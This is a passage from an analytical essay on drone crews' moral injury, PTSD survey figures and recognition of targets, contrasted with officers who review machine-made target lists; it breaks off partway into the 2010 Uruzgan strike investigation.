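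Blair and House (2017) analyse this closeness in *Avengers in Wrath*. Blair flew Predators and House counselled drone crews. They use the term "cognitive combat intimacy" for a crew's attachment to a target, and say it depends on how clearly the crew can see that he is a person and how long they have to absorb this. The work itself adds to the attachment, because a sensor operator guiding a missile has to guess where the man will run when he hears it, and does so by imagining himself in the man's place. Blair and House call this "hunter's empathy". It also makes the killing harder to bear, unlike the knowledge of Chamayou's hunter.

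Crews can spend hours more waiting for the right moment to fire. Blair and House retell the story of a pilot, himself a parent, who waited hours for a targeted man to walk far enough from his child for a safe shot. The missile killed the man and spared the child. The child then went to the body and began putting the pieces back into the shape of a person. The pilot asked for another crew to take over.

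Rauch and Ansari call this mixture of distance and closeness "distanciated intimacy". One of their diarists wrote of having "attended" a wedding in a family under surveillance, and later the burials of an aunt and several cousins after a strike. An operator said that on dull night shifts the crew would fly over a district they had nicknamed Michigan to catch up on the love life of a flashy local they called Kim Kardashian.

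Much of this affection was for people whom nobody planned to kill. Another operator liked to check on three locals nicknamed Tik, Trik and Trak. He also praised drones for letting crews precisely target those who "need to be removed from the world". He evidently saw the three locals as people, but that gave him no reason to hesitate over anyone else. Nicknames are weak evidence of seeing someone as a person, because people also give them to pets and television characters.

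The diaries also show that some crew members knew little about the reasons for a strike. One diarist was troubled by not knowing "who and how [someone] ends up on my desk". Another asked how he was supposed to know that the load under a sheet in a man's truck was a bomb and not part of the harvest. A pilot told Rauch and Ansari that whenever he had worked through the "pile of targets", there would be a new one.

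These crews were already working from lists, although people had made them. They could see a target's life in detail, but somebody else had judged whether he was a fighter. If a quick check of a machine-made list leaves out careful judgement of the individual, it mostly leaves out work that analysts and commanders did. Drone crews often lacked the evidence to make that judgement themselves.

### The watching and the aftermath

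Crews tend to describe the watching, the strike and its aftermath together. The pilot who told Lee about watching a man with his family went straight on to describe people bringing the body to the man's wife and children, and someone sobbing so hard that they shook all over. This makes it hard to tell whether the weeks of watching or the sight of the family's grief affected him.

Campo asked everyone he interviewed how familiar they were with the people they had killed. If they had tracked someone for more than a day, he also asked whether they had developed a deep personal knowledge of him or an intimate connection to him. All of them denied having a personal connection, and no one could recall a particular reaction to killing a person they had tracked for a long time.

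This counts against the idea that long watching reliably produces attachment, but the result has weaknesses. Campo withheld, for security reasons, how many targets crews had tracked for long periods and for how long. An "intimate connection" is also a lot to admit to. A person can treat a man's life as important without feeling close to him, and one of Campo's interviewees, who felt good about his first strike, also "felt bad for their families". The diarists described a closeness that none of Campo's interviewees admitted to, probably in part because the diarists were writing in private and not answering an interviewer.

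The circumstances of the strike made a clearer difference. About 28% of Campo's interviewees reported negative emotions after a first strike. The share was higher for some kinds of mission:

| What happened on the mission | Crew members reporting negative emotions |
|---|---|
| Friendly troops were in danger | 53% |
| The strike caused, or nearly caused, unintended damage | 67% |
| The strike caused, or nearly caused, unintended casualties | 73% |

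The groups behind these figures were small, and Campo does not give their size, but the differences from first strikes were statistically significant. The figure for troops in danger has little to do with recognising the target, because the crew were afraid for their own side. The other two concern harm the missile did, or almost did, to someone or something other than the target. A sharper picture seems not to have mattered either, since crew members who had fired using high-definition video noticed more gore but reported no difference in how they felt.

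Several of the worst memories Lee collected also concern results. Jamie, a mission intelligence coordinator, took part in a strike on a Taliban vehicle carrying explosives. Lee told Brookman-Byrne that the strike killed four civilians and that Jamie's crew stayed overhead for hours, watching people remove the bodies. A sensor operator called Jake could not carry out another lethal strike after his first shot blew off a Taliban fighter's lower leg. Another sensor operator, Simmo, told Lee that 18 hours after returning from a school trip he had helped run, he watched someone cut off a prisoner's head. Simmo hadn't fired at anyone, but he was upset because he could do nothing to stop it.

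Watching a target for a long time could still make the aftermath worse. Crews presumably find it easier to see a stranger weep over a body than a woman whose housework they have followed for three weeks. Shift work offers a way to test this. Some people follow a man for days and go home before the strike, while others come on duty, fire, and then watch the funeral of somebody they first saw that day. If the watching causes the harm, the people who went home should suffer too. Campo interviewed only people who had killed, so his sample leaves out those who had only watched. Blair and House also report that crews did not stay with one target day after day, and might follow several in a week.

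Blair and House were puzzled to find that the better crews knew certain targets, the less the strike troubled them. To explain this, they distinguish between "tragic" enemies, such as soldiers answering a king's call to arms, and "malicious" ones, such as Islamic State leaders who raped children and beheaded captives. Killing a tragic enemy gets steadily harder as the crew get to know him, while killing a malicious one gets harder at first and then easier once they learn what he has done. On their account, the risk of moral injury is greatest when a crew can see that the target is a human being but cannot see why he should die, as with the diarist who didn't know how people ended up on his desk.

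Blair and House base this on conversations with crews and on Blair's own experience, and they give no measurements. Blair is hardly neutral, since he once got into a shouting match in an operations centre with someone who doubted a target he thought was justified. But if they are right, crews drew more comfort from knowing what a man had done than from anything they saw him do on video, and a reviewer with a good file could know that too. Blair and House also describe staff who put a good deal of effort into telling crews the story of each campaign and the people in it. The obvious danger is that these staff have a lot of influence over which enemies seem malicious.

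### Pride, enjoyment and indifference

About 94% of Campo's interviewees said their first kill had affected their emotions, relationships or thinking. Many of the effects were pleasant. Most felt they had accomplished something, one said that a strike brought "street cred", and one wanted to kill more. Four were euphoric for more than a day, which Campo attributes to the mission's success rather than to the killing.

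Seventeen people had both good and bad feelings about their first strike. Typically they were glad to have helped troops on the ground and sorry to have taken a life. They come close to what a defender of recognition might hope for, since they thought the killing was right and still counted the death as a loss.

How crew members felt also depended on things that had nothing to do with the target. In squadrons that commonly socialised after a strike, 15% of members reported negative emotions after their first kill, compared with 36% elsewhere, though socialising afterwards could not have changed how well they recognised the person they killed. Former fighter and bomber pilots had fewer bad reactions than any other group, and sensor operators had more than pilots.

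Physical tension during a strike isn't evidence of recognition either. Lee watched a sensor operator hold his breath for the half-minute a missile took to reach an Islamic State fighter on a motorbike. Lee attributes this kind of tension to crews' fear of hitting civilians or allied troops, and to the pressure of knowing how many people are watching the video. One very experienced crew member described himself as "absolutely cold" during strikes. Ken, who had left the Reaper, said he had enjoyed the work and missed the thrill. When he sees helicopter footage of a car chase on television, he starts planning how to hit the car.

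Nobody told Lee that they regretted a particular strike or would take it back. In his conversation with Brookman-Byrne, he suggests this may be because pilots can refuse a shot, so the strikes they would have regretted never happened. Another possible reason is that regret is hard to live with for someone who has to go back to work the next day.

The diarists dealt with their doubts in different ways. Twenty relied on a sense of duty, including one who decided that "it's not my job to question authority or motives". Seventeen looked for a new purpose, such as honouring dead comrades or enabling girls to go to school. A smaller group treated the work as a well-paid job, which one of them thought was better than selling burgers. Fourteen people left, some from each of these groups, and one wrote that he "needed to get away from watching people die on a screen". Rauch and Ansari found that nearly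 all of the new recruits left, but only a few of the experienced staff did.

Repetition seems to dull these reactions even when the picture stays clear. Blair and House report that at the height of the campaign against Islamic State, crews could not remember all the people they had killed. They write that feelings about killing can fade almost to nothing when crews go too long without a break. Nige, one of Lee's interviewees, said that killing had become "very, very normal", and he thought about how strange that was only afterwards. The routinisation that Renic and Schwarz describe evidently also affected crews who had hours of video of each target.

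### Strikes that crews delayed or refused

Crews' actions are better evidence than their feelings. Twenty-two of Campo's interviewees, more than a third of those he asked about it, told him of times when they delayed or refused a request to kill because something "did not feel right". All 22 believed they had prevented unintended deaths or damage. Campo could not check this, and people are likely to remember their own part in such events favourably. But these accounts are enough to show that crews did not see themselves as simply carrying out orders.

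British crews have similar powers. The pilot in particular can refuse a shot, and the crew can abort a strike while the missile is in the air, for instance if a civilian walks into the blast area. According to Brookman-Byrne's interview, Lee's book describes several refusals.

Most of this restraint was meant to protect bystanders. The pilot who waited for a man to leave his child behind was protecting the child, and he killed the man as soon as he safely could. Ross, another of Lee's interviewees, found it harder when a strike did not happen, perhaps because civilians were nearby, because the target was then free to go on killing. He was willing to hold fire, but there is no sign that he was glad for the target.

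Sparing a target for his own sake was much rarer. Four of Campo's interviewees had opted out of a mission to avoid killing, and two of them hid this from their superiors. Two interviewees, possibly the same two, had quietly rearranged the flying schedule. The air force had also taken at least ten people off flying duties in four years because they were averse to killing. These people seem to have objected to killing in general rather than to killing a man they had come to know.

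Jake came closest to weighing the life of a particular target. His crew had legal authority to strike either of two men but could not hit both with one weapon. He told Lee he had wondered what right he had to decide which of them would live another sixty years and have grandchildren. His question shows recognition in a strong sense, but he didn't need weeks of video to ask it.

Long watching gives a drone crew time to act on a doubt. The drone can circle for hours while they ask for another check or wait for someone to come out of a house. Campo does not say how long his 22 interviewees had been watching before they held back, so readers cannot tell whether the watching caused their doubts or only gave them time to act on them. An officer who spends 20 seconds on an entry on a machine-made list can still reject it, but a doubt has to occur to him within that time.

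### A close view for a few minutes

In Ukraine, pilots of small attack drones often see a person from much closer than a Reaper crew does, but for much less time. Many fly first-person-view (FPV) drones, which the pilot steers into the target while watching the feed from the drone's camera. Their accounts help show whether what matters is how long the pilot watches or how close the view is.

Dmytro Havinskyi hunted Russian soldiers with Mavics, which are small commercial drones, until 2023. Interviewed by Terajima (2026) in *You try not to look at the face*, he says his one rule was not to look at a soldier's face before the kill shot, because it "could stick with you". The rule makes sense only if a glimpse is enough for recognition, even when the pilot doesn't know when the soldier eats or what his children are called. This supports the view that closeness can bring recognition without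 long watching. It also shows that a pilot can anticipate recognition and avoid it by looking elsewhere on the screen.

A close view does not guarantee, however, that a pilot will recognise a civilian or hold back. *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds* (Bellini, 2026) describes footage from a Russian FPV drone whose pilot had about 15 seconds to look at a young civilian and attacked anyway. Russian military channels celebrated the "elimination" of enemy forces until independent monitors realised who was in the video. There is no account from the pilot, who may have mistaken the civilian for a soldier or may have known and not cared.

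Neither case cleanly separates the effects of duration and closeness. Havinskyi was fighting an invasion of his own country, and soldiers near the front have reasons for fear and anger that a crew in Nevada does not. Two pilots also cannot represent the many thousands on both sides. But the Russian pilot had slightly less time than the 20 seconds the Israeli officer reportedly spent on each name, and having a live picture of the civilian did not lead him to spare that person.

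## Health surveys of drone crews and what moral injury shows

Interviews show how some drone crew members felt about killing, but not how many were harmed by it. The most often quoted figure is 4.3%, the share of US Air Force drone operators who reported the symptoms of PTSD in a survey published in 2014. Eglin Air Force Base's *Top 10 RPA myths busted* (RPA means remotely piloted aircraft) cites it as reassurance, while Live Science's *Drone Pilots Suffer PTSD Just Like Those in Combat* cites it as a warning.

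Eglin and Live Science both go beyond what the survey supports. Eglin compares the 4.3% with the 8.7% of Americans who can expect to have PTSD at some point in their lives, but the survey asked only about the past month. A closer comparison is the roughly 3.5% of American adults who have PTSD in a given year, and the crews' rate is slightly higher than that. Live Science writes that the 4.3% had moderate to severe PTSD, though no clinician had examined them. Its headline also fits badly with the article's own comparison, in which 10 to 18% of troops returning from deployment have PTSD.

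### How common PTSD is among drone crews

The 4.3% comes from *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014). Commanders emailed every Predator and Reaper operator based in the continental United States, and 1,084 people, or 49%, filled in an anonymous questionnaire. They rated how much each of 17 symptoms had bothered them in the past month because of a military event. The 4.3% represents the 47 people who reported at least one symptom of intrusion, three of avoidance and two of heightened arousal, all at a moderate level or worse.

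The response rate was 57% in Air Combat Command but only 27% in the special operations command. Special operations forces did much of the long watching of wanted men, so the survey may have missed many of the crews who knew their targets best. About a quarter of the respondents had also deployed to combat with manned aircraft. Since the questions covered any military event, some of their symptoms may have been unrelated to drone work.

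Medical records give a much lower figure. According to Chappelle and colleagues, fewer than 1% of the air force's drone operators had a PTSD diagnosis and were receiving treatment for it. But crews have good reason to avoid doctors, because the antidepressants usually prescribed for PTSD put a crew member on non-flying status, according to Tanner Yackley, a former Reaper sensor operator, in the Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*. Records therefore probably miss many cases, while a questionnaire may count people whom a clinician would not diagnose.

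Chappelle's group has published two other estimates. An earlier survey of 670 operators, in 2012, found that 5% were at high risk of PTSD. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) covers 715 crew members, of whom 6.15% met the symptom criteria, according to Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019). The higher figure doesn't mean that PTSD became more common, because everyone in the 2019 sample had watched at least one traumatic event as it happened, and psychiatrists had changed the criteria by then.

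The American military has also compared drone pilots with pilots who fly in their aircraft, using medical records from 2003 to 2011. Otto and Webber (2013) found no significant difference in diagnoses of mental disorders, including PTSD, depression and anxiety. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, quotes this result to support a claim that the two groups have similar rates of PTSD and moral injury. But moral injury is not a diagnosis, so Otto and Webber's comparison could not have detected it. Similar rates could also have different causes, since a fighter pilot may fear dying, while a drone pilot is safe but sees far more of the people on the ground.

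Kieffer and Stahlman later studied records up to June 2019 and found that both groups of pilots had fewer mental health problems than the rest of the air force, while drone support staff had about as many as everyone else. In *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, a review of research on drone crews, Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues point out that pilots may be healthier or just less willing to report a problem.

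*The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress symptoms* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) reports on 41 Israeli drone operators studied between April and December 2014, a period that included that summer's war in Gaza. The study found no sign of clinical PTSD, but only about 30 operators completed the PTSD questionnaires. Nine operators had mild depression and eleven had anxiety. The operators belong to a small community, and Gal and colleagues acknowledge that some may have feared being recognised from their answers.

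| Who took part | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 670 US Air Force operators (2012) | High score on a PTSD questionnaire | 5% |
| 1,084 US Air Force operators (2014) | Pattern of PTSD symptoms | 4.3% |
| 715 US Air Force crew members exposed to trauma (2019) | Pattern of PTSD symptoms, newer criteria | 6.15% |
| US Air Force operators in medical records | PTSD diagnosis and treatment | Under 1% |
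| 41 Israeli operators (2016) | Scores on several questionnaires | No sign of clinical PTSD |
| 40 drone crew members (Phillips and colleagues, 2019) | Probable PTSD | None, though 30% had milder symptoms |

Some other figures are less useful. Norrholm and colleagues write that 46 to 48% of operators had psychological problems that significantly affected their work or personal life, and the Special Operations Association repeats this. The 46% may well come from a survey Gal and colleagues describe, in which 46% of 900 operators reported high stress. High stress is much more common than PTSD in almost any demanding job.

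Two reviews also describe a figure of 8.2% differently. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields and their impact*, a review by the Chinese military doctors Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), gives it as the share of US Army drone operators who developed PTSD within 24 months. Norrholm and colleagues' review gives it as the share of drone operators who received any mental health diagnosis in their first two years. The matching number and period suggest that both reviews drew on the same result and that one misdescribed it. Until it is clear which one did, the 8.2% is not good evidence that PTSD is twice as common as Chappelle found.

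PTSD probably affects about one in twenty drone crew members as measured by questionnaire, and fewer as measured by diagnosis. That is a serious number of people in a force of thousands, but it doesn't support the popular picture of crews traumatized by what they have watched.

### Long hours, bystander deaths and killing

In 2014, Chappelle and colleagues tested whether eight factors, including age, rank and shift pattern, predicted PTSD symptoms. Two did: working at least 51 hours a week and having been in the post ("on station") for at least 25 months. Together, these two factors explained only about 3% of the variation in symptoms. The background questions did not cover whether respondents had killed anyone, so the researchers could not test the effect of killing.

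The 2019 study included more questions about what crews had seen. Long hours again predicted symptoms, as did the number of events in which bystanders died and a sense of sharing responsibility for a bystander's death. This fits what Campo's interviewees told him about strikes that harmed, or nearly harmed, people other than the target. Feeling responsible may contribute to PTSD, but people with PTSD also tend to blame themselves, so the illness may have come first.

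The work itself accounts for much of the distress. Norrholm and colleagues conclude from recent studies that the strongest predictors of distress are overwork and a feeling that the job lacks meaning. In the Israeli study, operators with more than three years in the job had about twice the average depression score of newer ones. Gal and colleagues think this difference could reflect burnout over a career. Combat experience made no significant difference, but only nine participants lacked it, which is too few to rule out an effect. Gal and colleagues also summarise a study that used clinical interviews and found no current cases of PTSD among drone crews. Its more distressed participants did not consider remote warfare an important cause of their distress.

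In their review, Xue and colleagues report that operators who do only surveillance have less moral distress and fewer intrusive symptoms than those who also carry out strikes. This suggests that the harm comes from killing rather than watching, though they describe some of the evidence as preliminary and say that rates of diagnosed PTSD may not differ.

Neither watching nor killing alone explains the pattern of distress in a 2022 study by Bufford and colleagues, which Norrholm and colleagues summarise. The study divided a large sample of crew members into a distressed group and a healthy one. The distressed group contained more pilots who fired weapons, but also more imagery analysts, who watch strikes without firing. Sensor operators, who follow the target closely and guide the missile to him, were more common in the healthy group.

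Wayne Phelps, a retired US Marine officer, surveyed 254 airmen for his book *On Killing Remotely* (2021). In Norrholm and colleagues' summary, 73% of the sample were people who had fired weapons and who reported the most psychological trauma, followed by 11% who had assisted, such as sensor operators, and 11% who had watched, such as intelligence staff. These figures add up to 95%, so they look like shares of a single total rather than rates of trauma within each job, and they don't show that 73% of drone pilots are traumatised. Phelps's explanation is that people suffer more when they feel a killing is their own act. This is plausible but hard to reconcile with the healthy sensor operators in Bufford's sample.

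None of these figures are broken down by how long crew members had watched a particular target. Chappelle and colleagues came closest in 2014 by defining exposure as time spent surveilling live operations, but they assumed that anyone who worked full time had 30 to 50 hours of it a week. A full-time operator who followed one man for a month would therefore have had the same exposure as one who saw a different street every night. WRVO (2011), reporting on an earlier air force study, linked crews' stress to watching the same families for days or months before an order to shoot. The study found only a handful of pilots with PTSD symptoms from combat operations, too few to test that link.

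The main surveys measured PTSD, depression or stress rather than moral injury. One of the Israeli questionnaires included a self-blame scale, and operators with and without combat experience did not differ significantly on it. However, blaming oneself for a trauma is only part of moral injury. In 2020 a group of medical experts advising the British Ministry of Defence named moral injury as a possible risk for drone operators and recommended more research on how killing affects their mental health.

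Congress has ordered a study that could fill part of this gap. According to the Special Operations Association, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Secretary of Defense to examine the extent of PTSD, moral injury, depression, burnout and anxiety among drone pilots, sensor operators and intelligence staff. The association's account gives no findings or completion date. The study's scope improves on the earlier surveys by including moral injury and intelligence staff. To learn anything about recognition, however, the researchers would also have to ask how long people watched each target, whether they were on duty for the strike, and what they feel guilty about.

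### Enemark's account of tele-intimate violence

Enemark (2023), in *Moralities of Drone Violence*, argues that a killer can also be a victim of the violence he commits. He calls drone strikes "tele-intimate" violence because crews kill from a great distance ("tele") but see the person closely ("intimate"). Strikes are most intimate when a crew has spent weeks following one man before killing him, and less so when it is protecting troops under fire and may see the enemy only briefly.

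Enemark focuses mainly on moral injury that comes from judging oneself. Someone who kills may come to believe he has betrayed his own idea of a good person, even if he obeyed every rule. Enemark gives three reasons why this could happen to drone crews. First, the camera shows them the target's ordinary life and then his death. Second, they move every day between a job where killing is expected and a home where it is forbidden, so they never settle into life at war. Third, they face no physical risk, although soldiers have traditionally felt that risking their own lives helped to justify killing others.

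Enemark gives three reasons why moral injury might occur: the camera, killing in safety, and the drive home after work. Only the camera has to do with recognising the target. A pilot could feel guilty about killing in safety without having seen a face, and could find the drive home unbearable after a day of bombing buildings that were thought to be empty but had people in them. Enemark accepts that cases are hard to count. Outside researchers rarely get access to crews, and the few former operators who speak in public, mostly critically, may not be typical.

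Low rates of PTSD among drone crews don't show that moral injury is rare. Jonathan Shay, the psychiatrist who introduced the term "moral injury", thought of PTSD as the persistence of habits that had kept a person alive while others were trying to kill him, and a crew in Nevada doesn't face that danger. Enemark also cites research by Rachel MacNair, who found in 2002 that people can have PTSD symptoms without guilt, and guilt without PTSD symptoms. But if PTSD and moral injury can occur separately, low rates of PTSD don't show that moral injury is common either, so its rate remains unknown.

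Some moral injury may appear in the surveys as milder distress. Norrholm and colleagues suggest that crew members with a lot of guilt and shame but few other symptoms would fall short of a PTSD diagnosis. This could be true of the 30% with milder symptoms in Phillips and colleagues' study, but nobody has shown that it is. Enemark has the opposite worry, that a military will treat an operator's guilt as an illness and so avoid asking whether he is right to feel guilty about the strike.

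Enemark explains why many people kill without moral injury by drawing on the psychologist Albert Bandura, who described eight ways in which people avoid condemning themselves. They may believe that a superior or a group is responsible, use bland words for what they do, ignore the consequences, or think of the victim as less than human. States sometimes deliberately help people avoid blaming themselves. For example, one rifle in a firing squad may hold a dummy round, so that nobody can be certain of having fired a fatal shot.

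Michael Haas, a former US airman, said that drone operators called children on the screen "terrorists in training" because they felt compelled "to remove their humanity". This is some evidence that the operators had noticed the children's humanity, because otherwise they would not have needed to remove it. An operator could see a child as a person, suppress the thought and feel no guilt.

### Whether guilt shows recognition

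The usual argument from moral injury, that crews suffered because they had come to see their targets as persons, depends on guilt being more common among people who recognised their targets than among people who did not. No survey has compared the two groups. Individual cases help a little more, because they show what people feel guilty about.

Norrholm and colleagues describe a Reaper sensor operator they call Tom, whose crew watched an important target for several weeks before firing a missile at his house. A wounded man came out of the ruins carrying a small child who was not moving. A clinical interview confirmed that Tom had PTSD, and he also felt intense guilt. His worst memories were of the child's body and the human remains, and he began to avoid birthday parties and cookouts. Tom's lasting guilt followed weeks of watching, but it supports the argument less than that sequence suggests.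 The guilt that Norrholm and colleagues describe centres on the child rather than the man whose life Tom had been following, so he could have felt it even if he had come on duty five minutes before the strike.

Their other patient, whom they call Jane, had never taken part in a strike. She investigated possible errors in drone operations, which meant watching recordings of collisions and unintended deaths again and again. After three years she became irritable and withdrawn. Later she had nightmares in which she was present at the events, and she felt significant guilt. When her therapist told her she had PTSD, she said this was impossible because she had only watched videos. Repeated exposure to violent death seems to have been enough to cause her guilt, which can't have come from killing someone she had recognised.

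Norrholm and colleagues report that drone pilots can also have survivor's guilt when they fail to save troops on their own side who are calling for help. This guilt is evidence that they valued the soldiers' lives, but not of how they saw the enemy. Yackley watched men play with their children, hug their wives and feed their goats, but his worst memories were of "what the people were doing to each other". He thought seeing this was more traumatic than seeing the aftermath of a missile strike.

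Guilt can also be mostly about oneself. Brandon Bryant, a former US sensor operator who says he suffers from moral injury, was part of a crew that waited for five men carrying explosives through Afghanistan to fall asleep, then killed them. *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* quotes him calling this "cowardly murder". Bryant may well have seen the men as people, since "murder" means killing a person. But "cowardly" describes the killer, and Bryant seems to have been troubled that the men had no chance to fight back. The article also quotes Frank Percy Crozier, a First World War sniper who gave up shooting defenceless men because "the game was dirty".

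Moral injury can also come from betrayal by a superior. In Shay's definition, it occurs when someone with legitimate authority betrays what is right in a high-stakes situation. A crew could suffer this if commanders lied to them about a strike, whether or not they had looked closely at the target. Phelps describes an American drone unit that refused to kill Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen and suspected terrorist in Yemen, because its members thought it illegal to kill an American without a trial. Their commander lost his job, and the CIA carried out the strike in September 2011. If the unit had obeyed, its members might have felt very guilty about taking part in what they believed was a crime. Their objection depended on al-Awlaki's citizenship, which they could have learned from one line in a file.

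Grief for a target can be misleading too. Alexander describes American bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan who named their robots, mourned them when they were destroyed and sometimes held something like a funeral. A few soldiers put themselves in danger to protect one. The robots had no lives to value, so familiarity and shared work must have produced the attachment. A crew's attachment to a man they have watched for weeks could partly arise the same way. The crew are right to think they are watching a person, but the strength of their feeling doesn't prove that this belief caused it.

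Researchers cannot tell from a health survey whether crew members who report no guilt have a clear conscience or never thought about the target. They might also survey crews too early. The psychotherapist Edward Tick, whom Alexander cites, thinks people who fight from a distance may start to see their enemies as human only long after they leave the military, if they ever do.

Guilt is therefore decent evidence of recognition when a person can say that he regrets ending this particular man's life, and why. Jake's question to Lee about which of two men would live to have grandchildren is an example. A score on a guilt questionnaire is much weaker evidence, and a diagnosis of PTSD is hardly evidence at all. By this standard, the interviews in earlier research are better evidence of recognition than the surveys, though the surveys have many more participants.

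### What is known about people who review lists

Alexander writes that the only information about moral distress and new military technologies comes from research on drone crews. If so, there is no rate of PTSD or moral injury among list reviewers to compare with Chappelle's 4.3%. A few Israeli officers have talked anonymously to journalists about the work, but their interviews can't show how common distress is. For now, predictions about reviewers are based on theory and on comparisons with other jobs.

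The engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, developed the idea of the moral buffer in the 2000s. A moral buffer is a layer of technology that lets its user feel less responsible for what they do through it. A screen can create one by showing an icon instead of a person. Software that recommends an action can create a stronger one, because the user may start to think of the decision as the computer's. Moral buffering is related to automation bias, but either can occur without the other. An officer might follow a bad recommendation and still feel terrible about the result, or check one properly and still feel that the killing was the machine's doing.

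Reviewers who work from a score are as distant from the target as drone crews, but they don't see the target and they also receive a recommendation, so Cummings's theory predicts that they will feel less guilt than drone crews. Less guilt would not mean that they care less about human life in general, since they may be compassionate people who see very little that would prompt their compassion.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that people learn moral judgment through years of practice, and that machines can take away that practice. She calls the result moral deskilling. Officers get better at noticing weak evidence when they spend hundreds of hours deciding whether a man's contacts and movements really make him a fighter. An officer who only confirms that each target is male never learns this, and will be of little use when the software makes an unusual mistake. Vallor also thinks that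 well-designed technology could improve moral skills, for instance by taking over routine sorting and leaving people more time for hard cases.

Her idea would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give experienced and new reviewers the same files, some with planted errors, and compare what they catch. If deskilling occurs, the experienced reviewers would work faster but judge no better. The test would measure whether reviewers judge individuals correctly, which matters more to the people on the list than how the reviewers feel.

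Alexander, a US Navy officer, thinks that at least some people who delegate killing to autonomous weapons will feel responsible for what the weapons do, and that they may suffer moral injury if a weapon kills unlawfully. The term for this is "moral enmeshment". Cummings makes the opposite prediction, though about lists rather than autonomous weapons. Many writers also expect people who delegate killing to a machine to feel detached from it.

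Alexander first draws on the sociologist Bruno Latour, who argued that a person and the tool they use form a new actor, so it is misleading to ask which of them did the deed. A marine cannot control a bullet after firing it, but doesn't blame the bullet. A company commander likewise feels responsible for what marines do out of sight. Alexander cites the attachment of bomb disposal teams to their robots as evidence that soldiers can form such a bond with a machine that moves by itself.

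The article's best argument comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In his example, a truck driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would tell him not to blame himself, but we would think something was wrong with him if he felt no worse than a bystander. Alexander applies this to the owner of a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian, and then to someone who launches an autonomous weapon. A list reviewer has a stronger reason than any of them to feel responsible, because he could have rejected the target but approved it.

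But the truck driver knows he has hit a child. A reviewer may approve several hundred entries and never learn which strikes took place, who was in the house, or whether the man was a fighter. It is hard to feel anguish about a particular death without knowing it happened. Alexander's argument is more convincing for a reviewer who also receives reports after the strikes, or reads about one in a newspaper years later.

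Williams's example is also a problem for the argument from drone crews. The driver had never seen the child before the accident, yet his anguish is as deep as anyone's. People can evidently feel lasting guilt over a death without having watched the victim for long. If reviewers turned out to suffer from moral injury, this would show that they felt responsible, but not that 20 seconds had been long enough for them to recognise anyone.

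Evidence from the jobs closest to list review is mixed. Bufford's distressed group included imagery analysts, which suggests that working in intelligence, away from the trigger, does not protect people from distress. Jane's case suggests the same about reviewing material after the event. But both jobs involve a lot of video, which some list reviewers never see. Reviewers do share the long hours and heavy workload that predict distress in nearly every survey, so an exhausted reviewer could score badly on a health questionnaire for reasons unrelated to the people on the list.

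### Whether sparing officers this harm is a gain

If list review does cause less moral injury than drone work, that could count as good news. Paul Scharre, whom Alexander quotes, writes that if autonomous weapons bore the burden of killing, fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury, which would be better in purely utilitarian terms. Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar go further and argue that militaries have an ethical duty to use such weapons in place of humans, partly to reduce this kind of harm. Moral injury is not worth inflicting for its own sake, and the state owes some care to the soldiers it sends to kill, who are often young.

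Scharre is nevertheless uneasy about it and thinks that "someone should bear the moral burden of war". Enemark argues on more practical grounds that states should reduce the risk of moral injury but not eliminate it, because people who fear doing wrong are more likely to hold back. An operator who expects to live with what he does may refuse a doubtful strike, which benefits the person on the ground.

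Enemark wants states to give operators more freedom to refuse strikes and to honour those who do, at least when no friendly troops are in immediate danger. Operators could then avoid moral injury by not firing when they think it wrong, rather than needing treatment afterwards. The weakness of his argument is that it assumes conscience mostly restrains people. An operator may feel just as guilty about refusing a strike if the target goes on to kill someone, and some of the guilt that Norrholm and colleagues describe concerns failures to protect allies.

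Whether reducing distress is a gain depends on how a military does it. Shorter weeks and better staffing would probably help crews, and would not harm the people under the drone. Showing gory footage to fewer staff would help too, provided that somebody still establishes who died. Removing the picture, the reasons for the attack and the news of its results would also reduce distress, but these allow an officer to notice a mistake, so removing them would add to the danger for people he might have spared.

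List review may also move the harm from the approving officer to a drone crew. The officer may never see the target, but if a drone carries out the strike, its crew will. They may watch him come home to his children while knowing only that he was on a list, and afterwards they may watch the family search the rubble. If Blair and House are right that not knowing why a target should die adds to the risk of moral injury, a machine-made list without an explanation could protect the officer who approves it while increasing the risk to the crew who fire.

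## Investigations of strikes that followed hours of watching

Investigators can check whether a crew correctly identified the people on screen by comparing what the crew said at the time with what was later learned about the dead. Two American strikes in Afghanistan have unusually full records. In both, crews and analysts watched for hours and then mistook civilians for attackers.

### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

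Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), part of a long essay by the geographer Derek Gregory, continues the account from 2:45 a.m., when three helicopters took off from an American base in Uruzgan province. The special forces on board were going to search the village of Khod for insurgents. A few miles away, about 30 civilians, including shopkeepers, students, patients and families with small children, were setting out in three vehicles. Most were Hazaras, a minority whom the Taliban had long persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety.

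An AC-130 gunship began tracking the vehicles at about 5 a.m., and at 5:08 its crew saw two drivers flash their headlights. At 5:14, when nearly all the watching was still to come, the ground unit radioed that its commander intended to destroy the vehicles and everyone in them, according to *Anatomy of a tragic error*, The Week's shortened version of David Cloud's reconstruction for the Los Angeles Times.

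Before attacking, the commander still had to establish that the people had weapons and posed an imminent threat. He could not see them, so he relied on a Predator crew at Creech and on video analysts in Florida, known as screeners. The gunship ran low on fuel and left at 5:34. The Army's inquiry found that the Predator crew tracked the convoy for three and a half hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) gives more than four hours, but that figure includes tracking by the gunship and the troops on the ground.

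Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* recounts those hours from the Army's file. At 5:36 the screeners reported at least one child beside an SUV. The sensor operator swore and said he didn't think "they have kids out at this hour". The pilot asked why the screeners were so quick to report children but not rifles. When the screeners reported two children, he told the ground unit there were two "possible" children. A few minutes later the screeners wrote that a man had helped a child into the SUV. At about the same time, the crew thought they saw men throw somebody into a truck, and the pilot reported a potential use of human shields.

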